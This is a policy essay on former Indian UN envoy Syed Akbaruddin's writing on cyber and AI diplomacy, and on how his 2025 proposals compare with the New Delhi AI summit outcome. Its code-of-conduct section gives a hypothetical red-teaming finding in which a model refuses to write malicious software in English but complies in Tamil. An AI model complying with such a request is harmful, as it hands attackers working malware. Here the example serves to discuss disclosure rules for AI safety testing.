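The IAS Hub's *A Quest for Order Amid Cyber Insecurity* (2020), a summary for candidates in India's civil-service examination, lists the obstacles to international rules. The internet's physical infrastructure falls under many national jurisdictions, and many of the networks belong to private companies with their own aims. Attack tools are cheap and also have peaceful uses, so it is hard to prove who used them or to check that a country has given them up. There was also no international body to monitor and advise.

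Akbaruddin had worked for such a body in the nuclear field, the IAEA, which may be why he noticed the gap. But the other obstacles suggest that a cyber version would struggle. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but a country can easily copy or hide malicious software.

He took up the subject again in a talk for Manthan, a public discussion forum in Hyderabad. The Hindu's *Weaponisation of globalisation a challenge, says former envoy* appeared on 9 April 2022, probably only days after the talk and some six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He argued that the links that made countries richer also gave them new ways to hurt one another. People picture soldiers and weapons when they think of war, he said, but this one was "being waged using a pen and paper", presumably meaning economic sanctions.

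One of his examples was the American rule change that stopped Google from working with Huawei, the Chinese phone maker. Another was Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. He said conventional weapons would have raised an alarm, but Stuxnet "hardly got noticed". That fairly describes the attack while it was under way, but researchers identified the worm in 2010, and it became one of the best-known cyberattacks.

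He credited globalisation with longer lives and less extreme poverty, and blamed the discontent on growing inequality. But greater interdependence had not made war obsolete, though many people had expected it to. *Weaponization of Global Connectivity*, an abstract by the organiser, Manthan, describes problems that need more cooperation "at a time when the dominant spirit is of inter-state competition". He had opened the 2017 speech with the same point.

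Akbaruddin ended with the "next wave of challenges": climate change, pandemics, cyberspace, outer space and the high seas. The speech had included all of these except pandemics. AI, which had come first in his 2017 list of technologies, does not appear in the newspaper's account of the talk.

In 2023 he contributed a chapter called "Challenges of Cyberspace Diplomacy" to *Gearing Up for Digital++*, a book from the Data Security Council of India, an industry body. In their introduction, Vedashree and Sharma (2023) summarise his argument that cyberspace still had a "nebulous diplomatic status" and that the way it was developing called for states to intervene. He questioned the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups help run the internet alongside governments.

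His 2020 column contains part of the case against putting governments in charge, though it is natural for a diplomat to want that. If private companies own many of the networks, governments cannot secure them alone. Governments also have different aims in controlling the internet, and some want to censor it.

The invitation to write the chapter may have come through the school. Rama Vedashree, one of the book's two editors, used to run the Data Security Council and sits on Kautilya's advisory board.

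### Other commentary, and his reasons for writing on technology

Technology was a small part of his public commentary in these years. His 2021 book was about the World Court election, and in the 2023 Brookings podcast he discussed how China had blocked India at the UN. In an April 2026 interview, he argued that India should be more careful about commenting on world events, according to New Kerala's *Ex-UN Envoy* (2026). He said India was more vocal in the 1980s, when it had less at stake. India's integration with the world economy has since doubled to nearly 50 per cent of GDP. He wanted foreign policy to reflect what young Indians need, such as jobs and easier visas, and to be judged by leverage and results.

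This sounds more cautious than the 2017 speech, in which he dismissed "modest reform at the margins", but the two positions are compatible. A country that depends heavily on trade should be careful about whom it offends, and it also has more to lose if nobody agrees on rules for the networks that carry its trade.

Akbaruddin has said why technology matters to governments, but those reasons do not explain why he took up the subject himself. In 2017 he told the General Assembly that inventions people had expected to cure the world's ills were "actually accentuating our sense of insecurity". In 2022 he presented cyberspace as one of several problems that countries would have to solve together.

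The order of his writings suggests that he came to AI through diplomacy rather than an interest in the technology itself. He kept returning to areas where countries affect one another and lack agreed rules, and more and more of these areas involved technology. Some of the people the school invites have a different emphasis. Kant (2026), in *Chief Guest's Speech*, told that year's graduates that AI and other new technologies could improve governance and public services, whereas Akbaruddin had been more concerned with what governments might do to one another.

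Akbaruddin published proposals on AI in July 2025, when India was preparing to host an AI summit. The summit is a simpler explanation for the timing than the school, which probably did not lead him to AI. A policy researcher lectured there on India's strategic choices in AI, according to GITAM's *Guest Lecture by Dr Venkat Nadella* (2025), but not until that September.

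## The 2025 proposals for India's AI summit and what followed

The Hindu published Akbaruddin's article *India can reframe the Artificial Intelligence debate* on 21 July 2025, seven months before India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits. Four companies that coach candidates for India's civil-service examination summarised it under the same title: Vajiram & Ravi (2025), Vision IAS (2025), Believers IAS and SuperKalam. This account is based on their summaries, so the wording is theirs rather than his.

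Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit of February 2025 had a wider agenda, but the United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement, while China signed. Britain found the text unclear on global governance and too weak on national security, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The American vice president warned in his speech that Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation.

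Akbaruddin thought India could act as a bridge between the quarrelling blocs, since it had credibility with several of them. He also praised the IT ministry for opening a public consultation on the summit that June. He did not want India to try to build a global AI authority. The article made five specific proposals, unlike his 2017 UN speech, and a willing host could have started all of them without a treaty.

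### Pledges and scoreboards

Under his first proposal, each delegation would make a measurable promise for the following year, and a public scoreboard would show who had delivered. A country might promise to cut the energy its data centres use, or to offer AI courses in rural areas. He cited Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and UPI, its instant payment system, as examples of technology that serves everyone. Both are good evidence that India can build large systems, but they have little bearing on whether other governments would report their results honestly.

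A scoreboard works by embarrassing governments that miss their pledges. It needs a starting figure and a deadline for each pledge, and preferably someone other than the pledging government to measure progress. Governments would choose their own pledges, so a cautious one could promise what it already planned to do. Even so, the scheme would have cost little and given participants at the next summit something to check.

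The New Delhi summit did not adopt anything like it. Its declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains no national targets or deadlines. Governments instead "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary charters, platforms and guiding principles. During the summit week, India also set a Guinness record by collecting 250,946 pledges from the public in 24 hours for an AI responsibility campaign sponsored by Intel. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* describes this as ironic.

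India itself would have struggled with the data-centre example. At the summit, the conglomerate Reliance promised to spend $110 billion on AI and data infrastructure over seven years, and its rival Adani promised $100 billion for data centres by 2035. Singh and colleagues cite estimates that Indian data centres used 150 billion litres of water in 2025 and may need 358 billion by 2030. Their collection calls the lack of binding sustainability requirements a significant gap. A yearly Indian pledge on water or electricity would at least have made the data centres' consumption visible.

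### Money and languages for the Global South

Akbaruddin wanted a larger role for the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. According to Vajiram & Ravi's summary, he claimed that nearly half of humanity, mostly in these countries, was absent from leadership discussions at the first summit.

The list of states at Bletchley Park does not support this. It included India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people, as well as Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. By 2023 populations, the 28 countries had about three-fifths of humanity, which leaves roughly two-fifths missing. He may have meant the smaller session on the second day, which China did not join, but then the missing share would be well over half. He had a better case on Africa, since only three of its 54 states took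 part.

His remedy was an "AI for Billions Fund", with money from development banks and Gulf investors. It would pay for cloud credits (prepaid time on rented computers), fellowships and datasets in local languages. India would also run a competition to build models for 50 languages that have little digital text. Believers IAS says these would be Indian and African languages. The fund and the competition complement each other because a university needs both data and affordable computing time to train a model.

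No such fund came out of the summit. António Guterres called for a $3 billion global AI fund in his opening remarks, according to The Asia Group's *The big picture India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* (2026). On access to computing and data, governments took note of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter, which 25 countries and organisations endorsed. Representation did improve, with twelve African states endorsing the summit declaration, though Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, did not.

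At the New Delhi summit, thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, promised to strengthen their testing of models in underrepresented languages and cultures. This is related to Akbaruddin's idea on languages but is less than he wanted, because a test can show that a model is poor at a language without improving the model.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called the promise "a massive step forward" but feared it could become a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark (a standard test), and developers often rely on tests translated from English. A translated health test might omit questions Indians ask about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries. Bhatia and colleagues want independent evaluators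 to run such tests and companies to publish the results of their own.

### Shared safety tests

After the Bletchley Park summit, several countries set up institutes to test AI models, but they had no common checklist. Akbaruddin proposed a Global AI Safety Collaborative to standardise benchmarks, incident records and scripts for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm). A script might be a set of hostile requests with rules for scoring the answers. If Japan and Kenya both ran it on the same model, they could compare results, and a country without a testing institute could use all of these materials. India's own institute would publish free tools for checking models for bias and robustness.

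Publishing a test lets developers train their models to pass it, and no responsible government would publish requests that reveal how to make a pathogen. A working collaborative would probably have had to publish its tests for bias and reliability while restricting the dangerous ones to a few trusted institutes. It might also have duplicated existing work, since governments at the Seoul summit had already called for an international network of safety institutes. It would mainly have helped countries outside that network.

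The Trusted AI Commons, which governments recognised in the New Delhi declaration, is the closest match to any of Akbaruddin's proposals. It is a voluntary platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices that any country can adapt. But the declaration does not mention shared red-team scripts or incident records. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because experts had been calling for this kind of testing since 2023. There is no sign that officials used his article for this or any other outcome.

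The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in Seoul's and six in Paris's. One of the summit's own working groups had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", so some on the Indian side were comfortable with the term. Drafters may have dropped it to win signatures, particularly the American one.

### A code of conduct for frontier AI

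Akbaruddin's most demanding proposal was a code for AI companies. He placed it between American fears of overregulation, the European Union's AI Act and China's state control. At the Seoul summit, companies had promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks acceptably low. His code would also require them to disclose computing power above a threshold, publish the results of outside red-teaming within 90 days, and use an accident hotline.

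None of the summaries gives the threshold above which a developer would have to disclose how much computation it used to train a model. European law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while an American order of 2023, since revoked, required reports only above 10²⁶. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have to disclose that figure if the threshold matched the European one, but not if it matched the American one. Governments could use the figure to judge the model's size but not how dangerous it is.

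The developer then invites an outside team to attack the model. Say the team finds that the model refuses to write malicious software when asked in English but agrees in Tamil. If the deadline is counted from release, the developer has until 30 May to publish this. Believers IAS describes the duty as an outside audit within 90 days, which might allow the developer to keep the Tamil result private. On either reading, people could use the model for up to three months before anyone outside the developer learned of the flaw. A deadline before release would protect users better, though companies would resist it more.

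In June a hospital notices that the model has been recommending wrong doses, and someone calls the hotline. The summaries do not specify who would answer. If the company answered, the hotline would be little more than customer service, but if several governments shared the line, they could warn other hospitals the same day. Akbaruddin would have known a precedent from his years at the IAEA, which relays warnings of nuclear accidents between governments. A 1986 convention obliges governments to send those warnings, but no treaty would have backed his AI hotline.

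Vajiram & Ravi call the code "voluntary yet enforceable", which could mean that companies are free to stay out but have to keep the rules once they join. Governments could then enforce the code by buying AI only from companies in good standing, or consumer-protection agencies could treat a broken promise as deception. The European Union had published a similar code eleven days before the article appeared. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but signing helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them in any case.

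The European code has force because a law backs it. Akbaruddin was looking for a middle way that would avoid such a law, so his version would have had to rely on reputation and government purchasing. Companies with something to hide could decline to join. Governments already had plenty of non-binding principles. Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, date the first intergovernmental agreement on AI to 2019. Of the five proposals, the code would probably have mattered most if it had worked, but its design was the least complete.

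The thirteen developers in New Delhi accepted none of the three duties. Besides the language testing, they agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems. This should help economists who study jobs and productivity, but it will be of little use for judging whether a model is dangerous. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, complained that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these topics reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful, saying "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," as reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). He hoped the commitments would lead to binding international agreements.

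### An agenda that every bloc could sign

Akbaruddin's last and most modest proposal was a broad, inclusive agenda. He accepted that India could not end the rivalry between the United States and China, but thought such an agenda could soften its effects. A government that dislikes talk of safety might still sign a text on health, education and access to computing. But each firm demand gives some government a reason not to sign, so a text meant for everyone tends to contain few of them.

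Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Early reports counted 88 endorsers in all, and the list grew afterwards. The United States and Britain signed this time, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

The United States signed without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected global governance of AI in his summit speech and urged countries to build on American technology. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI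 warning from tech leaders* (2026).

India's own position had also become less neutral. On 20 February, during the summit, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains for chips and minerals. This was an awkward step for a country that wanted to be a bridge, although The Asia Group considers it hedging rather than a break with China, since India has mineral deals outside the alliance.

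### How observers judged the summit

Some policymakers told Nolan that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. Commercial announcements took up much of the week, and the Indian government expected more than $200 billion of investment over the next two years. An Indian university reportedly had to leave after a staff member presented a Chinese robot dog as the university's own work, according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026).

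Other critics focused more on what the summit left out. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes a shift away from governance and safety that began in Paris, with AI ethics and safety researchers increasingly meeting at side events. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* adds that the summit's new charters and platforms joined an already crowded field, and that the summit largely sidelined the UN's work on AI. That criticism matters for Akbaruddin's case because he had wanted India to bring existing frameworks together.

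The summit's defenders reply that the earlier meetings had neglected most of the world's concerns. Singh and colleagues argue that the New Delhi summit proved a developing country could set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win broad agreement. They also regard spreading useful AI to poorer countries as a legitimate aim of international cooperation that need not wait until safety has been addressed. Harsh V. Pant, a foreign-policy scholar, sees the summit as a "third way" between the American and Chinese models, consistent with India's habit of avoiding alignment without isolating itself.

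The defenders are right about the agenda and the list of signatories, the longest of any summit in the series. But Akbaruddin had asked for measurable progress, and nobody can check whether a government has kept a promise to take note of something. The companies' usage data, due by the next summit in Geneva in 2027, will be easier to check.
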